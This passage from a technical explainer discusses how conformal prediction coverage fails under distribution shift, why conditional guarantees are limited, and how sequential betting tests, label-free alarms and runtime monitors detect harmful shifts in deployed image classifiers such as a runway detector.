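Suppose 10% of equally frequent classes have a coverage of 0.2 and the rest have 0.93. The average is

0.10 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.857,

almost the same as in the audit. A tester who sees only this number might conclude that the sets are slightly too small everywhere.

Now suppose each failing class becomes three times as common as each of the others. The failing classes then make up 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25% of the images, and the average is

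0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.93 = 0.7475.

Coverage within each class is the same as before, so this drop comes only from the change in how often each class appears. A tester could have predicted it from the coverage of each class, but not from the average of 0.857. The benchmark average also weights every class equally, which suits few real applications.

In the audit, the sets contained the right label 97% to 99% of the time when the classifier's first choice was correct, and 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. CLIP's first choice was correct for 48% of the drawings. Its coverage was 98% when that choice was correct and 75% when it was wrong, which averages to 86%. Coverage collapses in classes where the first choice is nearly always wrong and the right label ranks far down the list. In those classes, the right label's median rank was between fifth and ninth.

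Larger models did not solve the problem. The strongest model in the audit, a large version of SigLIP, classified 73% of the drawings correctly, but 11% of classes were still below the floor.

### What the photographs revealed about the drawings

Sharma and Dutta found that measurements on labelled photographs only weakly predicted each class's coverage on drawings. They tested four measurements: coverage, accuracy, the classifier's confidence, and the probability it gave the right label. The rank correlations were 0.06 to 0.19. Accuracy on drawings had a correlation of about 0.7 with coverage on drawings, but a tester without labelled drawings can't measure it. They tested the photograph measurements one at a time, so a combination might predict more.

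Using photographs to calibrate a separate threshold for each class failed on drawings for a similar reason. On new photographs, it raised the worst class's coverage from about 0.20 to between 0.52 and 0.55. But the thresholds that worked for photographs had a correlation of at most 0.20 with those needed for drawings. The table shows this and other repairs for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch.

| Source of the thresholds | Average coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
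|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one threshold | 0.86 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| Photographs, one per class | 0.87 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
| Photographs, one per group of similar classes | 0.83 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
| Photographs and unlabelled drawings (Conf-OT) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| Labelled drawings, one per class | 0.91 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) introduced Conf-OT. The audit's version adjusts the scores of photographs and unlabelled drawings together to match the class proportions in the calibration data. This restored average coverage almost completely but did not improve coverage for the worst class, so a tester who monitored only the average would have considered the problem solved.

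Using the classifier's own guesses in place of true labels made the results worse, leaving 36% to 57% of classes below the floor. The guesses are wrong most often in the classes that need a new threshold. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% increased coverage for CLIP's worst class to only 0.31, with an average of 453 labels per set.

The failing classes in this audit appeared after a shift, but a class's coverage can be far below average without one. In a test on photographs of 196 car models, the calibration and test photographs came from the same source. CLIP's coverage averaged 90%, but its worst class had only 18%, far below that dataset's floor of 56%.

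### What labelled drawings added

With labelled drawings, coverage for the worst class rose to about 0.75. This is still below the 90% target, as Sharma and Dutta note, but it is not evidence that any class is still under-covered. With 50 images per class, chance alone would produce a worst-class coverage of about 0.74 even if every class's true coverage were 90%.

Setting a threshold for each class takes many labeled drawings. Five per class are too few for a finite threshold, so every prediction set has to include all 1,000 classes. With ten per class, the worst class had a coverage of 0.41 to 0.46, and with 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, 0.50 to 0.55. These results are close to what chance would produce. When the threshold is the highest of ten scores, some classes will happen to get ten easy drawings and a threshold that is too low. Among 1,000 classes tested on 40 other drawings each,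 the lowest coverage would typically be about 0.43. Anyone who used these thresholds would still get low coverage in those classes, but more labels would reduce the problem.

In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) tested skin-lesion classifiers on images from other sources. With one existing method, average coverage was 0.964, but coverage for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, was 0.770. Their own method uses labelled validation data to find weak classes, then uses separate data to set a higher threshold for those classes. It raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 0.970.

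The method can succeed without predicting exactly which classes will fail, because it also protects any class with too few validation examples to judge. Its success therefore need not contradict the finding that source data could not identify the failing classes. The method also abstains on unfamiliar images, which the coverage figures exclude. Its guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration data, so the results on the other sources are purely empirical.

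### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Classes are one way to divide up the images, and a failure region need not follow class boundaries. The strongest possible guarantee would be 90% coverage at every individual input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x,

where Y is the right answer and C(X) is the prediction set. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate a proof by earlier researchers that no useful method can achieve this without assumptions about the data.

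The reason is that a finite sample can't rule out a sudden change in a very small region. Suppose a method has this property, and take any image x and any label, say "teapot". Suppose also that a second world differs from the first only in a tiny neighbourhood of x, where the right label is always "teapot". If the neighbourhood contains one millionth of all images, a calibration set of 1,000 will include none of them with probability 99.9%. When that happens, the method receives the same data in both worlds and must give the same answer. In the second world it must include "teapot" for x at least 90% of the time, so in the first it must do so at least 89.9% of the time. A smaller neighbourhood brings this bound as close to 90% as desired.

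The same argument applies to every other label, so with 1,000 labels, the average set must contain about 900 of them. If the answer is a number instead of a label, the average interval is infinitely long. A method that ignores the image and returns every label 90% of the time and none otherwise does just as well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that these limits hold for easy data as well as hard data. They require only that no exact input occurs with positive probability, which is a reasonable assumption for photographs.

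A natural compromise is to ignore very small regions and require 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a share δ of the inputs. Raising average coverage to 1 − 0.1δ achieves this. If δ is 10%, average coverage has to be 99%, so only 1% of all inputs are misses. Even if all of them fall in one group with 10% of the inputs, that group's coverage is still 90%. For groups as small as one class in 1,000, average coverage would have to be 99.99%. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better than this crude solution if the guarantee has to hold for all groups of that size, so useful guarantees are possible only for a restricted collection of groups.

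### Guarantees over a chosen family of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from another way to write coverage at every input. It is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.9)] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. If f is never negative, it acts as an importance weight, up to a constant factor. The equation then states that coverage is 90% after a frequency shift that makes each input x more or less common in proportion to f(x). Covering every f is impossible, so they require the equation to hold only for a family of functions that the user chooses. If the family contains only constants, the result is ordinary average coverage.

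To get coverage for a richer family, they replace the single threshold with a function g(x) from the same family. They fit g to the calibration scores by minimising the pinball loss, which for 90% coverage is

0.9 × (s − g) if the score s is above the threshold g, and 0.1 × (g − s) if it is below.

Raising the threshold slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 0.9 for each score above it and increases the loss at a rate of 0.1 for each score below it. The two effects balance when 10% of scores are above the threshold. If g can take a different value in each group, the balance must hold within each group. The fit also includes the new image, with each possible label tried in turn, so the guarantee is exact for a finite sample. When groups overlap, the method fits all of them together.

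For any chosen list of groups, coverage is at least 90% in each one. If the scores vary continuously, it is also at most

0.9 + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of inputs in the group),

where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and five groups, the excess is at most 5 percentage points for a group containing 10% of the inputs. For a group containing 0.5%, the upper limit is above 100%, so the formula doesn't rule out very large sets.

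Like Patel and Jung's separate error limits for clear weather and rain, this guarantee holds for any mixture of the listed groups, as long as conditions within each group stay the same.

### What the user has to know in advance

The guarantee holds only if the user chooses the family before calibration and can calculate each function in it from the input alone. That rules out a group such as "all drawings of brooms", because the classifier has to predict whether a drawing shows a broom. Gibbs and colleagues had a similar problem with microscope images of cells from different experiments, because a new image might not come with a record of its experiment. They trained a model to estimate which experiment each image came from and built the family from its estimates. Coverage was then close to 90% in every experiment, while ordinary conformal prediction had uneven coverage. The calibration and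 test images came from the same 14 experiments, though, so this doesn't show what would happen in a new laboratory.

Adding every conceivable feature to the family does not solve the problem either. In a simulation where no feature was related to the answer, adding more features made the prediction sets larger. For very flexible families, the method no longer guarantees 90% coverage, but it can estimate how far coverage will fall short under a given reweighting. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) makes such families much faster to use and lets the user describe high-dimensional inputs by a few learned features. Two images with the same learned features then get the same threshold, even if the model fails on one kind of image and not the other.

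A failure region that nobody suspected will usually be outside the family. Suppose the runway detector's family contains only day and night, and its prediction sets never contain the true position on wet runways at night. If wet runways make up 10% of night landings and coverage is perfect on the rest, coverage at night is exactly the guaranteed 90%. In a rainy season when they make up 40%, it falls to 60%. The guarantee does not apply to this change because the new weights differ between wet and dry nights, and every function in the family treats them alike. Coverage in groups outside the family can still improve if they overlap strongly with groups inside it, but this is not guaranteed.

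No family of this kind would have repaired the loss on ImageNet-Sketch, because reweighting photographs never produces a drawing.

If some labels from the new distribution are available, they can help choose the groups. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split a small labelled sample in two. They use one half to train an audit model that predicts where the classifier will be wrong, and divide the inputs into groups by its predictions. They use the other half to apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to those groups.

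The guarantee holds for the groups that the audit model finds. For the inputs on which the classifier is truly unreliable, it weakens by

(1 + α) × (share of inputs put in the wrong group)/(share of inputs in the true group),

where α is 0.1 for 90% coverage. If the unreliable inputs are 10% of the total and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the guaranteed coverage is 0.9 − 1.1 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.68. If it misses the whole group, the formula guarantees nothing. That can easily happen with a small region, because the labelled sample may contain no images from it.

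## A deployed image classifier watched by a sequential test

The guarantees in the last section cover only groups listed before deployment. An operator can still find other failures after deployment by continuing to compare the classifier's answers with the correct labels. Suppose she accepts an error rate of 1% and wants an alarm if the true rate is higher. The labels arrive one at a time, and she wants to check after each one, because waiting for a fixed number could leave a failing classifier in use for weeks.

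### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

As the first section explained, checking an ordinary 5% test more than once raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. For a standard two-sided test of an average, ten equally spaced checks raise it to about 19%, and checking forever makes a false alarm certain.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated yes-or-no results with a true average of 0.6 and calculated an ordinary lower limit on the average, with a permitted error rate of 10%. At any single sample size, the limit was above the true average in about 10% of runs, as intended. When they recalculated the limit as results came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once quickly passed 10%.

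One repair is to divide the permitted error among the looks, for example by giving look number i a share of 6/(π²i²). These shares add up to 1 over infinitely many looks. But if the total permitted error is 5%, the 100th look gets only 0.0003%, so the evidence at that look has to be very strong. Most of this caution is unnecessary, because successive looks use almost the same data and tend to be wrong together. In the same simulation, the corrected limits were much looser than a limit designed for continuous use.

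### Wald's test and the betting test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, compares two exact claims, such as an error rate of 1% and one of 5%. Each wrong answer is five times as likely under the 5% claim, so it multiplies the evidence for that claim by 5. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The tester accepts the 5% claim if the product reaches an upper limit and the 1% claim if it falls to a lower one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the higher error rate, Wald's approximate limits are 0.8/0.05 = 16 and 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21. An operator doesn't need the lower limit, because a deployed classifier still has to be monitored after it passes.

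Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that Wald's test requires known distributions under both claims. An anytime-valid test can drop that requirement by treating the problem as a bet against the claim that the risk is at most r. The operator starts with a wealth of 1, and after each labelled image she multiplies it by

1 + b(e − r),

where e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and b is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1/r. If the risk is at most r, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow. The alarm sounds when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

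By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, however many times the operator looks. Suppose α is 0.05 and she stops betting as soon as she has 20. Her expected wealth can't exceed the 1 she started with, so she reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

The risk may also vary from image to image, as long as it never exceeds r given the earlier results. Successive video frames can easily violate this condition, so the operator of a runway detector would do better to bet once per landing.

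She can also run a separate bet against every possible value of r. The values whose bets have not yet reached 1/α form a confidence sequence, a confidence interval that holds at all times simultaneously. Its lower end is a running lower limit on the risk.

### How long the alarm takes

Let r be 1% and let b be 4.04. A wrong answer then multiplies the wealth by 5 and a correct one by 0.96, the same factors as in Wald's test. If the true error rate is 5%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

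0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0413

per image. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 73 labelled images. The average delay is somewhat longer, about 87 images, because the wealth can pass 20 only at a wrong answer and usually overshoots.

A small failure region takes much longer to detect. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every image from a region that makes up 1% of the traffic, and on 1% of images elsewhere. The total error rate is about 2%. The best bet is now b = 1.01, which doubles the wealth at each error. By the same calculation, detection takes about 765 images, of which only about eight come from the failing region.

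The operator doesn't know the true error rate, so she doesn't know which bet to make. If she keeps b at 4.04 when the error rate is 2%, her wealth shrinks on average, and the alarm will probably never sound. She can instead split her initial wealth equally between the two bets. The alarm then sounds by the time one half has grown 40-fold, which takes about 89 images at an error rate of 5% and 942 at 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use methods that adjust each bet using only earlier results.

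If she suspected the region beforehand, she could bet only on images from that region. With b = 19.2, the first failure multiplies her wealth by 20 and triggers the alarm. One image in 100 comes from the region, so she needs about 100 incoming images and one label to reach it. She has to choose the region before seeing its results, and she needs a way to recognise its images without knowing their correct labels.

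She might want to watch 20 suspected regions at once. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Dividing the 5% equally among the tests leaves 0.25% each and raises the threshold from 20 to 400. One failure can no longer reach the threshold, because even the largest permitted bet multiplies the wealth by only 100. Two failures in a row at b = 19.2 can, and they take about 200 images of traffic to occur. This is still almost four times as fast as the test on all traffic, but only if the failing region is on the list.

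### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many methods for detecting distribution shift raise an alarm whenever the inputs change. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that some changes do no harm and that false alarms can lead to expensive retraining, so their test compares error rates instead. It calculates an upper limit on the error rate from labelled data collected before deployment, and a lower limit that it updates as labelled data arrive in service. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Each limit typically gets half of the permitted false-alarm probability.

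One of their simulations shows why the distinction matters. A classifier separates two overlapping groups of points, and class 1 makes up 25% of the original data. By the simulation's formulas, it misclassifies 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. The error rate falls to 8.7% if class 1's share drops to 10%, and rises to 26% if the share grows to 75%. Both changes are frequency shifts, but the error rate rises by more than the tolerance of 5 percentage points only when class 1's share exceeds about 44%.

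The upper limit came from 1,000 labelled points and was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, so the alarm sounded only if the lower limit passed about 20.2%. If the true error rate is 26% and the bet's share of the false-alarm probability is 2.5%, the best possible bet needs about 380 labelled points to pass that threshold. It would need about 175 if the original error rate were known exactly. Collecting more labels before deployment can therefore shorten the delay before the alarm sounds in service.

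Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then fed it altered ones in batches of 50. They set the alarm for a 10% increase in errors. They ran each kind of alteration 50 times. Moving and distorting the digits, which arguably bothers a human reader least, was the only one that was consistently harmful. The others included motion blur and zigzag lines drawn across the digits.

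They also tested prediction sets on small photographs with three levels of artificial fog. They built the sets to contain the right label at least 90% of the time and set the alarm for a drop of 5 percentage points. Only the heaviest fog consistently caused a drop that large. The same test could therefore have caught the loss of conformal coverage in the spacecraft study, if someone had supplied the true poses.

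The conformal test martingale, another kind of sequential test, measures evidence against the claim that the data all come from one distribution. In simulations, it did not detect a shift that had happened before monitoring began, because the shifted data were consistent with each other. It also behaved much the same under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. A test based on error rates avoids both problems because it compares them with a fixed standard.

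### Shifts that begin late

In these experiments, the altered images began with the first batch, but a deployed classifier is more likely to work well for months before something changes. For this reason, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, decided against a sequential test because it "only applies if all of the test data is shifted".

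Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that their false-alarm guarantee holds even if the distribution keeps changing, so the objection is too strong as a statement about validity. But it is right about the delay. Suppose the operator makes the bet with b = 4.04 while the error rate is 1% for the first 1,000 images. Her wealth will typically fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If the error rate then jumps to 5%, the alarm takes about 670 images instead of 73, because her wealth first has to recover.

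A better bet can't entirely remove the problem when the test concerns the average risk since monitoring began, as theirs does under drift. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5% after 10,000 images, the average stays below 2% for another 3,333 images, so an alarm set for an average of 2% would have nothing to detect until then.

Jang and colleagues test only a window of recent images. They train a second classifier to tell these images from the original training images. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. With 50 recent images and 50 training images, 61 correct predictions out of 100 would be enough for an alarm at the 5% level. The second classifier predicts the source of each image before learning from it, so the method needs no separate test set. It doesn't need labels either.

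The method has two drawbacks. It detects any change in the inputs, harmful or not, and its 5% false-alarm rate applies to each step separately. Jang and colleagues argue that the second is unavoidable, because a test that limited false alarms over all time could not guarantee detecting a late shift.

Changepoint methods are a compromise that allows false alarms to happen eventually but controls the average time until the first one. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Gary Lorden's 1971 construction, which turns any valid sequential test into a changepoint method. A new test starts at every image, and the method raises an alarm as soon as any test rejects. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ images.

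With δ = 5%, this guarantees an average of only 20 images before a false alarm, so the operator needs a much smaller δ. At δ = 1/10,000, the threshold for her wealth is 10,000, and a jump to 5% errors takes about 223 images to detect, however long the classifier has worked well. If she gets one labelled image a minute, false alarms come about once a week at most, on average. With a fixed bet, she can replace the thousands of tests with a single one by resetting its wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a procedure called CUSUM.

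*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) applies changepoint detection to the classifier's scores, which are available without labels. Its real-data example concerns changes in how common dengue is. The method assumes that only the class proportions change, not how each class looks, so an appearance shift violates its assumption.

### Alarms without labels

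The operator may not need a label for every image. If she labels a random tenth of the traffic, she will have the 73 labels she needs after about 730 images. The choice of images must not depend on how difficult they look. If engineers reconstruct the runway's position from flight records, the labels might arrive late, which would delay the alarm. In other cases, the labels never arrive.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. They use labelled data to choose a threshold above which the second model flags an input as a probable error. In service, they track the share of flagged inputs. For yes-or-no errors, it is related to the error rate by

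error rate = flagged − false flags + missed errors,

where false flags are flagged inputs that the first model got right, and missed errors are wrong answers without a flag. All four quantities are shares of the traffic.

Amoukou and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the error rate in service by adding the assumption that false flags are no more common there than in the labelled data. Suppose that 10% of the labelled inputs were flagged, and that false flags made up 2% of all labelled inputs. If 15% of inputs are flagged in service, at most 2% of inputs are false flags, so the error rate is at least 13%. Their calculation also allows for sampling error.

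A shift can break the assumption by making correctly classified images look difficult. If fog raised the share of false flags from 2% to 5%, the real error rate in the example could be as low as 10%. In the paper's tests on tabular data, the assumption held only about half the time, but the violations were usually small, often less than one percentage point.

The assumption protects only against false alarms. If a shift causes errors that the second model doesn't flag, the share of flagged images stays the same and the test raises no alarm. Missing such errors is probably the greater danger under an appearance shift, because the second model was trained on failures from the old images.

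The main image experiment used a frequency shift, which suits the method better. A network trained on celebrity photographs did poorly on men with blond hair, and after 4,990 images the researchers began to show it many more photographs of blond men. The second model predicted the errors weakly, explaining about 35% of their variation. Even so, the lower limit based on flags stayed close to one calculated from the true errors, while simply averaging the predicted errors gave a much later alarm. But the labelled data already included blond men, so the second model could learn that they were difficult to classify.

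A larger test used income predictions for people in different US states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 records after the change, and 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

Other label-free methods test one batch at a time. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, measure the share of images in a recent window that the classifier answers with high confidence. They call this share coverage, yet another meaning of the word, and low coverage suggests a shift. Ginsberg et al. (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train several classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data. If the classifiers can easily disagree on the new data, the training data probably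 do not determine the right answers there. Neither method by itself accounts for repeated testing.

### Models that adapt during use

Some classifiers keep adjusting to unlabelled images after deployment, which is known as test-time adaptation. This can help with fog or noise, but it can also make the classifier worse, and in the worst case the classifier gives every image the same label. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the label-free test to such models. The method flags an image when the classifier gives its own first choice a low probability, so it doesn't require training a second model. Because adaptation can change the classifier's overall confidence, the method readjusts the threshold for a flag at every step by running the current version of the classifier on the stored labelled images.

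Their assumption is weaker than the previous one because it allows false flags to become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of missed errors. In the example, if false flags rise from 2% to 5% and missed errors make up 4%, the error rate is 15 − 5 + 4 = 14%, so the lower limit of 13% is still correct. If missed errors make up only 1%, the error rate is 11% and the limit is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires the labels the method was meant to do without.

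They tested four ways of adapting a model, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%, which is high for a safety system. When they added severe noise to ImageNet photographs, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for all four. It stayed silent on unaltered photographs and on satellite images from later years, where the increase in errors was within the tolerance. It also sounded when a model had collapsed to predicting a single label. The assumption usually held for the adapting models after the first few steps, but it failed throughout the severe-noise test for a model that did not adapt.

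The choice of what to flag also matters. For methods that adapt only the classifier's last layer, the confidence-based limit was so loose that it missed severe shifts. The researchers got a tighter limit by flagging images that lay far from the typical image of every class. An operator without labels would have had no direct way to tell that this change was needed.

### Runtime monitors for landing

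A sequential test can show that a classifier has become unreliable, but not whether a pilot should trust the current image. Runtime monitors are meant to show this by accepting or rejecting each image or answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a runway detector trained on the first version of the LARD dataset.

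The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operating domain, for example on a vertical path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. The second measures each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejects images with values that were extreme in the training data. The third checks signals in the detector's last layer and rejects patterns unlike those of correct detections.

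The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
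|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and internal signals | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they reject about half of the errors. But they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would remove 41% of the errors. Almost 18% of the accepted answers are still wrong. Adding image statistics to the other two monitors made the detector unavailable more often without making its accepted answers more reliable. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

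They then altered the test images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness, which left the flight data unchanged. Under the strongest brightness change, the detector's error rate was 60.5%, and the monitor based on image statistics rejected every image. Rejecting every image is safe if a pilot or another instrument can take over. But under a medium "frosted" blur, the error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, while the monitor rejected 19.4% of images, close to the 19.1% it had rejected before.

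These results also show how a label-free alarm could go wrong if it treated the monitor's rejections as flags. On the unaltered images, 15.0% of images were falsely flagged. In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected 94.7% of images, so subtracting 15.0% would give an error rate of at least 79.7%. The true rate was only 29.3%. The estimate would be too high because false flags had risen to 66.6% of images. Under the frosted blur, the same calculation would give a lower limit of 4.4%, which is correct but far too low to trigger an alarm.

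The blur raised the share of images rejected by the monitor of internal signals from 10.6% to 17.0%. A sequential test that bets against the claim that this rate was still at most 10.6% would raise an alarm after about 160 independent images, without any labels. The operator would then know that something had changed, but would need labelled images to find out that the error rate had nearly doubled.
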